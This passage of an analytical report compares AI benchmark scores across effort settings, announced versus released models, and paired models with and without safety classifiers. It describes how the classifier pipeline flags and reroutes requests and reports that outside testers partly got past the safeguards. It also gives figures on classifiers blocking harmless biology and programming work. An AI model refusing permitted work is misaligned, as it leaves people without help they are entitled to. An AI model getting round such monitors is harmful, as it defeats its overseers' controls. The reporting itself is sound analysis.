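FrontierCode provides the clearest example of a score that falls as effort rises. Cognition, which develops programming agents, built the benchmark's 150 tasks from real changes to open-source software. The model receives a copy of the code and a description of one issue, then works alone until it finishes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change works, and further criteria cover code quality. The project should be able to accept the change without human editing, so any edit to a file outside the task's scope counts as a failure, even if it is correct or helpful.

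On the extended version of the test, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, with 63.6%. At high effort and above, it more often made small, unrequested changes. Anthropic's examples are a comment added to a neighbouring file, an edit to a documentation page, and a new automated check where the model could have reused an existing one. The share of tasks on which the requested change was correct still kept rising as effort increased.

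How much this matters depends on who receives the work. A maintainer who has to review every changed line may agree with the grader, but someone working alone on a small project might welcome the extra documentation and see higher effort as an improvement.

Longer reasoning does not always cause such a fall. Claude Fable 5, the previous model, kept its changes within scope more often at the same settings, and its score kept rising with effort, reaching 64.9% at xhigh. The best setting therefore differed between two models from the same developer on the same test.

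Prompting can recover some of the loss. When Anthropic added an instruction to be brief and avoid unnecessary comments and documentation, Fable 5.1 made fewer edits outside the task. The company still reported the scores from the unmodified test, which are easier to compare with those of other models. But with a better prompt, the same model may be able to beat its published peak at high effort. The unwanted edits, like the unfinished jobs at low effort, are partly a problem with instructions, but when a sweep uses one prompt throughout, the whole difference is attributed to effort.

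Unconfirmed figures for Fable 5.2 also show a decline on FrontierCode, from 49.1% at xhigh to 45.7% at max, while the cost per task rises from $14.19 to $44.70. If the figures are accurate, a customer who chose max would pay about three times as much for a lower score.

Other declines are harder to interpret. Opus 5 fell from 89.8% at high to 88.4% at max on Vibe Code Bench, a drop small enough that it could be chance. But the higher settings cost much more, so they would be worse value even if the scores were equal. Fable 5 also did best at high instead of max in the vending-machine simulation. Results there depend on a long series of business decisions, and a model that deliberates more over each one doesn't necessarily make more money.

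Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer, as PaLM 2 did when Snell and colleagues had it revise its own work. Newer models have had far more training in long reasoning, so they probably do this much less often, but the risk may remain.

A time limit can also produce this pattern, because a model that takes longer may not finish. Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, as very sensitive to time limits. Version 4.0 largely fixes this by allowing more time. Removing the limit gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but a worse one of what customers with deadlines will get.

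High effort can be wasteful even when it does no harm. At the high setting and above, Fable 5.2 reasons before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Anthropic found that instructing the model to answer directly did not stop this, so the only remedy is to lower the setting for easy messages. Developers can change the setting partway through a conversation, and Anthropic suggests planning a job with the model at medium effort, then raising the setting for the long stretch when the model works alone. A standard sweep doesn't test such combinations, because each run uses one setting throughout.

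## Announced results compared with the products that followed

An effort sweep covers settings that customers can already buy, but companies often announce their most impressive results before there is a product, using far more computation than customers will get. The drop from the announced score to the product's score usually isn't a direct measurement of what customers lack, because the company keeps changing the weights until release. The best-documented case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 and released in April 2025.

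### What o3-preview scored

ARC-AGI-1 is a test made of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule, such as filling each enclosed area with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes very little knowledge. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports that people solved the puzzles for about $5 per puzzle. Language models had done badly on the test, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

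ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. OpenAI chose the two configurations, one with 6 attempts at each puzzle and one with 1,024. ARC Prize later named this version o3-preview to distinguish it from the o3 that went on sale.

| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
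| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle (latest estimate) | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize puts the difference in compute at 172-fold. Dividing the token totals by the number of attempts gives the same number of tokens per attempt in both columns, so the model made more attempts in the expensive run rather than reasoning for longer in each one. Many of the attempts could run at the same time, so the wait grew only about elevenfold.

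Multiplying compute by 172, or doubling it about 7.4 times, raised the score by 11.8 points. That is about 1.6 points per doubling, which fits a logarithmic pattern in which each additional point takes more compute than the last. For most purposes, this is a small gain for so much extra compute. But the share of puzzles the model got wrong fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, so someone who badly needed right answers would have had about half as many failures.

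OpenAI did not explain how the system produced an answer from 1,024 attempts. ARC Prize speculated that a second model had evaluated lines of reasoning and guided the search. A customer who paid for 1,024 attempts might therefore not have matched the score.

The cost has been even harder to establish, because OpenAI had no price for o3 when ARC Prize ran the test. The first estimate for the expensive run was about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, and the estimate rose to possibly $30,000, according to a report republished by BusinessGhana. Mike Knoop, an ARC Prize co-founder, considered o1-pro a closer match because of the amount of compute it used. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, a later and cheaper model. At $80 per million tokens, the run comes to $4,560 per puzzle.

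The run used 5.7 billion tokens in total. Its price varied tenfold depending only on which price list was applied, so tokens are a better basis than dollars for comparing it with other runs.

### The o3 that customers received

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with three effort settings, and ARC Prize tested it within days. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. The model returned only 93 of 100 answers at medium effort, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as wrong, so the score could have been as high as 60%.

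At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. In most other cases, it failed to respond or ran out of time. ARC Prize kept this run off its leaderboard because the answers that arrived early were more often right, so a score based on them alone would have overstated the model's performance. Customers who chose high effort for similar puzzles presumably had the same trouble.

At medium effort, the released o3 therefore scored 34.5 points below the best o3-preview result and 22.7 points below the cheaper one. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 and o3-preview were different models, so the gap does not show that the company kept a third of one model's ability from its customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI described the released o3 as smaller, with a different architecture. OpenAI had also adjusted it for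 chat and other products, and had trained it to accept images as well as text.

The training data differed too. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training. The rules allow this, and none of those puzzles was in the test, but training on similar puzzles probably raised its score. OpenAI said it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI data. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3-preview without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many points it added.

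Compute also differed, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that the amount used for o3-preview was not available in the product. A rough calculation suggests that the number of attempts explains only a small part of the drop. Going from six attempts to one halves the number about 2.6 times. If each halving lowered the score by 1.6 points, o3-preview would have scored around 72% with one attempt, about four points lower but still far above 53%. The true figure could be lower, because the first few extra attempts often help more than later ones. But unless it was much lower, most of the drop came from the different weights or from less reasoning within each attempt, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

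Customers never received o3-preview, so comparing it with the released o3 means comparing two different models. Two smaller gaps come from running the same model in different ways. o3-preview gained 11.8 points from extra attempts, and the released o3 gained 12 points between low and medium effort, a setting customers could change. ARC Prize published the cost of that change only for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, where medium effort roughly doubled the price of a task, from $1.22 to $2.52, but raised the score only from 1.9% to 2.9%.

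Public models now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than o3-preview did with 1,024 attempts. These models have new weights, so their scores don't show how much of o3's own ability was unavailable to its users in 2025.

### o3 on FrontierMath

On the same day in December 2024, OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, using a very large amount of compute. No other model had passed 2% at the time. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original maths problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, which had access to many of the problems. When Epoch AI ran the released o3 itself in April 2025, the model solved about 10%.

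The weights had changed, as they had for the ARC-AGI puzzles. The test was different too, since OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have had a stronger scaffold or let the model use more compute.

OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score close to what Epoch AI later measured. If that score came from the same weights with less compute, the configuration, rather than the change of model, could account for most of the 15-point difference. FrontierMath would then be better evidence of a gap within a single model than the ARC-AGI scores. OpenAI has not published enough about the two runs to confirm this. It could have tested it by running the released o3 with the December setup on the same 180 problems.

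### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that its AI system had scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its system's.

Within two weeks, Google added a mode called Deep Think to its $250-a-month plan and described it as a variation of the model that had won gold. The competition system took hours over a hard problem. The subscribers' version was faster, and it reached bronze level in Google's own tests on the same six problems. Bronze medals that year went to scores of 19 to 27 points, so the subscribers' version was 8 to 16 points short of the announced score. Google gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians.

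Of the announcements in this section, this one comes closest to a company measuring the gap within a single model. Google attributed the difference mainly to speed, which suggests that it had reduced the amount of reasoning. However, "variation" could also mean that Google had trained the model further, and the company didn't say whether the weights were identical. Subscribers couldn't have bought the mathematicians' version at any price, because access depended on Google's permission.

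OpenAI's subscribers got nothing comparable at first. OpenAI called its Olympiad system an experimental model and said it would not release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which followed in August, was a different model, so the gap was between released and unreleased models.

Outsiders then showed that a public model could do far better on those problems than an earlier test had suggested. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had given Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems, generated 32 answers to each and used a model to select the best. Gemini scored 13 points, below a bronze medal. The researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang used the same model with software that made it check its proofs, find the errors and revise until the proof held up. They reported full solutions to five of the six problems, which would earn 35 points. MathArena's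 graders didn't mark those solutions, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but strict grading can't easily explain a difference of about 22 points. Any customer with API access could have built that software, but most users lacked the method.

### The Llama 4 Maverick in the public ranking

Announced results can also exceed the product's performance without extra compute. LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo-style ratings. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, the second highest on the site.

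Meta earned the rating with an "experimental chat version" of Maverick tuned for conversation, as its announcement disclosed. People could download only a different version. The experimental version's answers tended to be long and enthusiastic, with plenty of emoji. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

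Tuning a model for conversation changes its weights, so the fall in rank reflected a difference between two models rather than a gap within one. The two versions may also have differed little in ability. LMArena's voters pick the answers they like better, and the version they prefer could be no better at programming or mathematics, so someone who downloaded Maverick for such work may have lost very little.

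### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced on 20 November 2026 that a collaboration with Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No customer had come close to achieving anything comparable with a model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

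The proof is correct. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, and outside mathematicians ran their own checks. One of them, Rubinstein (2026), reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. People therefore don't have to trust Anthropic's test conditions, as they must with most announced scores. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, which any paying customer can use. But the finished proof contains no record of which weights produced it, how many attempts failed or what software managed the work.

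Anthropic has disclosed little about any of this. In the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the model Claude and gives no version. The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 within that period, on 9 November. Alpöge could have used the older models, the new ones through early access, or a model that Anthropic has never released, and could have switched partway through. If the model was Mythos, an ordinary developer could use the same weights under the name Fable, but if it was an unreleased model, no customer could have run it.

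Anthropic has not disclosed the amount of computation either. In Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blogger who does mathematics with AI argues that it must have been enormous. The blogger's own recent result, which was much smaller, took more than two weeks of computation on one Claude and one ChatGPT subscription and cost $1,300, including extra payments for the strongest models. The blogger guesses that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computation, which would cost at least $1.3 million at the same rate.

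The guess rests partly on the size of the proof, which is a poor guide. Alpöge had said that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days later Alpöge admitted this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had also made the Lean version long on purpose and expected most of it to prove unnecessary. On 25 November, a version appeared with only 76,000 lines, compared with about 17.4 million in the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

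Writing out a proof costs little compared with finding one. If a line of Lean takes 15 tokens and a million output tokens cost $50, the price of GPT-6 Astra, writing out the original proof once would cost about $13,000, and the short version less than $60. Nearly all the rest of the bill would have been for exploring ideas, repairing failed steps and rereading earlier work. The published files don't show how much of this work there was, so the total could plausibly be $1 million, or much less or more.

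The blogger's claim about the scaffold is better supported. Even at 500 tokens a page, 60,000 pages would take up 30 million tokens, and Claude Code's context window holds one million. Some software had to divide the work and track how the pieces fitted together. That software wasn't necessarily private, because Claude Code can already read and write files as needed. But coordinating 175,187 files in six weeks probably took many copies of the model working in parallel, and a subscription's usage limits would have stopped that almost immediately.

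Alpöge disclosed more about the human contribution. According to the announcement, Alpöge started from a simplified version of the problem, where two very different ideas could be combined, and led Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then took over much of the invention. For example, it proposed how many theta lifts the argument needed to chain together. Theta lifts convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me."

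Other evidence suggests that the guidance mattered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judged that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. An earlier Quanta report, summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasted Alpöge's months of work with the hundreds of results OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. An outsider can't copy Alpöge's instructions, because the announcement gives only a broad outline, which experts told Quanta made no sense to them.

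A subscriber on a $200 plan could not have run the same project. A university or a company with a few million dollars possibly could have, if Anthropic sells access to the model used and the rate limits were high enough. It would also have needed a number theorist with the right idea. That idea was something to be discovered, like an unknown prompt, and outsiders had the same starting point because OpenAI had published its related result on 6 October. They may also have had the same model. Until Anthropic discloses the model version and the amount of computation, the proof is strong evidence of what Claude can do with expert help, but only weak evidence that customers were denied anything.

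### What an announcement can establish

A genuine announced result proves that some configuration of some model reached that level. If the company later sells the same weights, anyone can measure the gap within that model by subtracting the product's score from the announced one. If the weights change before release, the difference in scores also reflects the change in weights. Weaker new weights, which o3 seems to have had on the puzzles, make the within-model gap look larger than it is, while stronger ones can hide a real loss from lower compute.

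Companies also choose which results to announce. A company can try several configurations on several tests and publish the best combination, and it has little reason to announce an expensive run that achieved nothing. Averaging the well-known cases would therefore exaggerate how much extra compute usually helps. However, o3-preview's score was still rising between 6 and 1,024 attempts, and nobody has reported its score with 10,000.

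ARC Prize responded to the o3 result by requiring testers to report measures of efficiency, such as cost, along with scores. That helps, but a within-model comparison also requires knowing the exact snapshot, the scaffold, the number of attempts and how the final answer was chosen. The most useful check would be for the company to repeat its announced run on the snapshot it sells. For o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, that would have meant giving the released model 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. By ARC Prize's latest estimate, the original run cost $456,000, so few outsiders would have paid for such a test.

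## The same weights with and without safety classifiers

In the o3 and Olympiad cases, the company may have changed the weights between the announcement and the product. Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic reserves for vetted customers, share the same weights. Anthropic released the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. In the system card, Anthropic describes Fable's additional safeguards as protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable scores lower than Mythos on the same test at the same settings, the cause is either the safeguards or chance.

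Anthropic suspended both models within weeks. They came back on 1 July with a new classifier in Fable. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases. Anthropic released the 5.1 pair in September and the 5.2 pair in November.

### Who can use Mythos

The safeguards on Mythos 5 vary by customer. Anthropic first offered the model to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software, and lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them but not the biology and chemistry ones. It planned to do the reverse for biologists.

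Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes the company had set up by September. The Life Sciences Verification Program gave researchers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards that allowed professional research and development. The Cyber Verification Program gave security professionals some models from the weaker Opus and Sonnet families with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos soon. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, while Anthropic worked with the US government on wider access. By the November release, Anthropic had expanded both programmes.

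A vetted biologist can therefore still lack access to the model's hacking ability. Anthropic tested Mythos on cybersecurity with every safeguard off, so the scores measure what the weights can do, which may be more than a particular Mythos customer can use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same per token, so a Fable customer can't get this ability by paying more and would need permission.

### What happens to a flagged request

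Fable's classifiers look for four kinds of request. Two are cybersecurity, and biology and chemistry. The others are distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train a competing model, and work on building frontier AI models, the most advanced ones. When someone sends a cybersecurity request in the chat app, the process goes like this:

1. A detector called a probe reads Fable's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. The probe screens all traffic.
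2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier.
3. The system combines the verdicts of the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block Fable from answering.
4. If it blocks Fable, the app sends the request to an Opus model and tells the user which model answered.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it uses two stages, but saving compute is a likely reason. Reading activations that Fable has to produce anyway takes little extra compute, whereas running a second language model on every conversation would take a lot.

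The last step differs between products. By default, a developer who uses the API gets a refusal with a code for its category. The developer can write software that retries the request on another model, or ask Anthropic in advance to do this automatically. Some other Claude products always fall back to another model, and the customer can't turn that off. The same request can therefore produce a good answer from Opus in one product and an error message in another.

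Test scores also depend on this choice. In most of the September tests, an Opus model completed the tasks that triggered the safeguards. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic instead gave Fable 5.1 a zero for such tasks, so a customer with a fallback might have done better than that score suggests.

The size of the gap also depends on which Opus model takes over. At launch it was always Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5, which narrowed the gap for biologists without any change to Fable's weights. Cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in September, presumably because Opus 5 is much better at attacking software. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 52.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

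A fallback can also change how the system behaves. When Anthropic ran its automated behaviour audit on Fable 5.1 with the classifiers and fallback switched on, the system scored slightly worse on several measures of safe conduct. The older models that take over sometimes act less responsibly than Fable 5.1 would have, although they are less capable of doing serious harm.

### The paired scores

Anthropic has published scores both with and without safety classifiers for only a few tests. The table includes the score of the Opus model that took over from Fable 5, where Anthropic gives one. A dash means there is no figure.

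| Pair | Test | Mythos | Fable | Gap | Trials that fell back | Opus 4.8 alone |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| June (5) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 | 20.9% | 82.7% |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 | – | 69.2% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 | – | 88.6% |
| | OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0.0 | – | 83.4% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% | 42% | 3 | – | – |
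| September (5.1) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 | – | – |
| November (5.2) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The classifiers made almost no difference on the SWE-bench tests. The half-point gap on SWE-bench Verified amounts to two or three of its 500 problems, well within the range of chance. Someone who uses Fable for ordinary programming gets nearly all of the model's capability, and much more than Opus 4.8 could offer.

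The gaps are larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that each model tried five times. Opus 4.8 took over partway through about 93 of Fable's 445 trials and worked on them to the end. Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos. Mythos beats Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points on the whole test, so if those trials had been typical, giving Opus that fifth of the work from the start would have lowered Fable's score by only about one point.

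If the other trials went equally well for both products, Fable lost about 18 points on the trials that fell back. This may be because the classifiers fire most on the tasks where Mythos has its biggest lead, or because Opus does poorly when it continues a job that another model planned. Chance may also have contributed, since the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points by a rough calculation.

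The September result is firmer. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 harder tasks, many of them in science and engineering. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each task and Fable 5.1 fifteen times. The 5.1-point difference is about twice its standard error, so if the two products performed equally well, a gap that large would appear only about one time in 25. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test. The classifiers therefore removed more than half of the lead that Fable 5.1's weights have over Opus 5.

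The three-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is weak evidence of a difference in capability. The test's public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, based on five trials per task, which is almost exactly the score Anthropic reports for Mythos 5. The leaderboard's score for Fable 5 therefore differs from Anthropic's score for the same product by nearly three points.

Franzen describes a launch comparison of the November pair in which Mythos 5.2 leads on the cybersecurity and protein-design tests and Fable 5.2 leads on most of the others, including programming. Franzen doesn't give both models' scores for any test, so the pair doesn't yet add to the measurement.

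Anthropic ran nearly all of these tests itself, and it has a commercial reason to show that Fable loses little. It could also have run more paired tests. In September it listed most results under a joint heading for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is reasonable if the classifiers rarely fire on those tests. Outsiders can't check how often they fire without the number of fallbacks on each test.

### Where the classifiers are meant to work

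At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions on average, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest. The rate can vary widely with the user's work. A virologist might trigger the safeguards and lose access to Fable in nearly every session, while a group of accountants might never trigger them.

Long jobs are also more likely than short chats to be interrupted by mistake. If a classifier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing by mistake at each step, the chance of an interruption is 0.5% in a five-step conversation and about 18% in a 200-step job. This may partly explain why a fifth of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials fell back when so few ordinary sessions did.

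Anthropic did not publish cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers fired so consistently on these tests that Fable 5 would score about the same as Opus 4.8. Readers can then estimate the gap in the areas the classifiers target by comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Estimated gap |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Firefox: writing a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
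| ExploitBench: stages of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw and using it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |
| BioMysteryBench: hard biology questions | 46.1% | 40% | 6.1 |

The gap ranges from about 6 to about 80 points. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw from a description, so a customer who falls back from Fable on such a task loses little ability. The newer weights are far ahead at turning a flaw into a working attack, so a fallback on that task removes most of the ability.

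These estimates could be too low for an ordinary customer. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards against cyber misuse, and Anthropic recommends that people who need it for work with both offensive and defensive uses apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Opus may also refuse requests from customers without that approval. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests without passing them to another model, it made no progress on the offensive tasks, so the gap in that mode equals Mythos's entire score.

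On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The system seems to let a conversation continue until its purpose is clear enough, so the user may receive some of Fable's work before the switch.

The gap in exploit writing grew in September, even though Anthropic loosened the safeguards. Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 98% of trials, but flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8%. The estimated gap therefore rose from about 80 points to 89. If a company keeps improving the weights but not the fallback model, the gap in restricted areas will widen with each improvement, even without new restrictions.

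The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found that it did better on expert-level hacking tasks than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The institute also tested Fable's safeguards before the launch and partly succeeded in getting past them. Anthropic considers getting past them extremely difficult but not impossible. An attacker who did so would face a smaller gap than the one in the table, but honest customers would still face the full gap.

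The launch safeguards sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8. The six-point difference on BioMysteryBench may understate the loss for researchers, since exam questions test only part of their work. In a blind comparison, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1 later designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, and nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. Fable users can't use that ability, because the classifiers send molecular design requests to Opus 5. Anthropic gives no success rate for Opus 5 on the same targets, so the size of the gap is unknown.

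### The cost to harmless work

Many of the requests that fell back in the first two months were harmless, as Anthropic expected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because a classifier that could tell a worried patient from a bioweapon maker would have taken weeks or months longer to develop. Anthropic chose to release the model earlier for everyone else and give biology users a worse product in the meantime.

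Even people find it hard to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin by having the classifier also block requests that are very probably harmless but close to dangerous ones.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that innocent requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. One observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

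Standard refusal tests missed nearly all of this. In June, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with its classifiers on. Fable declined 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% on the company's chat site, no higher than the rates for earlier models. The test counts questions that the system declined to engage with, so an answer from Opus presumably counted as a success, even if the user had paid for Fable.

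The classifiers also blocked some ordinary programming. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from only its compiled version and documentation. Programmers may do this to replace old software whose source code is lost, but studying compiled programs is also a common step in finding ways to attack them. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its June results for this test because the cyber classifiers blocked that kind of task. In September it published a score of 86.3% for Fable 5, close to Fable 5.1's 87.6%, but did not explain what had changed.

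Anthropic required 30-day storage of all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from businesses, to help it catch misuse. A firm whose rules forbid suppliers to keep its data could not have used either model. In September, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use Fable with no data retention while it prepared a system that stores the records on the customer's own servers.

In August, Anthropic announced the first large cut in false alarms. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the rules for which biology requests the classifier should stop, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet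 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The cybersecurity cut came with Fable 5.1 in September, when Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, which the earlier classifiers did not allow. Requests to find flaws in compiled programs still go to Opus, since defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Requests for exploits also still go to Opus, as do requests for penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's system with permission.

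Neither percentage shows how many false alarms remain. If 1,000 biology requests a day fell back before August and 150 did afterwards, the drop would be 85%, but the remaining 150 could be mostly dangerous requests or mostly innocent ones. In August, Anthropic described the biology figure as the drop in all biology fallbacks, but in September it described the figure as the drop in alarms on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two drops would be the same only if nearly all of the fallbacks had been harmless questions of that type.

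The cuts seem to come at least partly from better accuracy. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on Anthropic's test of how many harmful cybersecurity requests they catch, and they blocked far less defensive programming than Fable 5's did. They still blocked more of it than Opus 5's safeguards did, which Anthropic attributes to a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

### The safeguard that users could not see

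Users know when they get a fallback in the chat app, but one of Fable 5's original safeguards took effect without any notice. It applied to people who used Fable to develop frontier AI models, for example by designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across thousands of chips.

*10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which said that Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective instead of handing the requests to another model, and that users would not see the intervention. The card said Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt before the model read it, by using steering vectors to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of extra weights that are added to the model. A customer whose answers came from the fine-tuned version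 would not, strictly speaking, have been using the same weights as everyone else.

Anthropic said the safeguard was meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers, who might build systems as dangerous as its own without equally strong safeguards. It said it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard would enforce that ban on the people most willing to break it. The company also has a commercial interest in slowing its competitors, and one heading in the system card contains the phrase "competitive use safeguards". An outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

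The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their traffic. The true share was probably lower, since AI developers are likely to be heavy users.

Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Hiding an intervention avoids showing people who break the rules which requests to disguise, but it has serious practical drawbacks. An engineer who got a poor answer could not know whether the problem was hard, the model was weak or Anthropic had interfered, and might spend days looking for a mistake that wasn't there. Customers could not report false alarms they didn't know about. Anyone who tested Fable on AI research tasks could have unknowingly published the weakened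 version's score as the model's real ability. Because customers could not tell whether they were affected, the 99.9% who were not also had reason to doubt their answers.

Anthropic replaced the safeguard within two days of the launch. According to the list of changes dated 11 June, requests about frontier AI development now fall back to an Opus model, as requests about cybersecurity or biology do. The gap may have grown for customers who make these requests, because the Opus model could be worse than the secretly weakened Fable. But they can now see the gap, measure it and take their work elsewhere.

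Anthropic never published a score for the weakened version that customers briefly used, so nobody can express that gap in points. The company said early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which led to apparent distress, so the method could do a lot of damage to performance. It also said the launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard, but it did not say whether the reasoning failures had stopped.

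### Vetted access at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also offers vetted users a model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber. Franzen mentions it as a rival to Mythos 5.2 but does not explain how it relates to GPT-6 Astra. It could be Astra with some safeguards relaxed, which would make the two a pair like Fable and Mythos. Alternatively, OpenAI could have trained it further on security work or to refuse less. Its weights would then differ from Astra's, and a higher score would be weak evidence of what Astra's users are missing.

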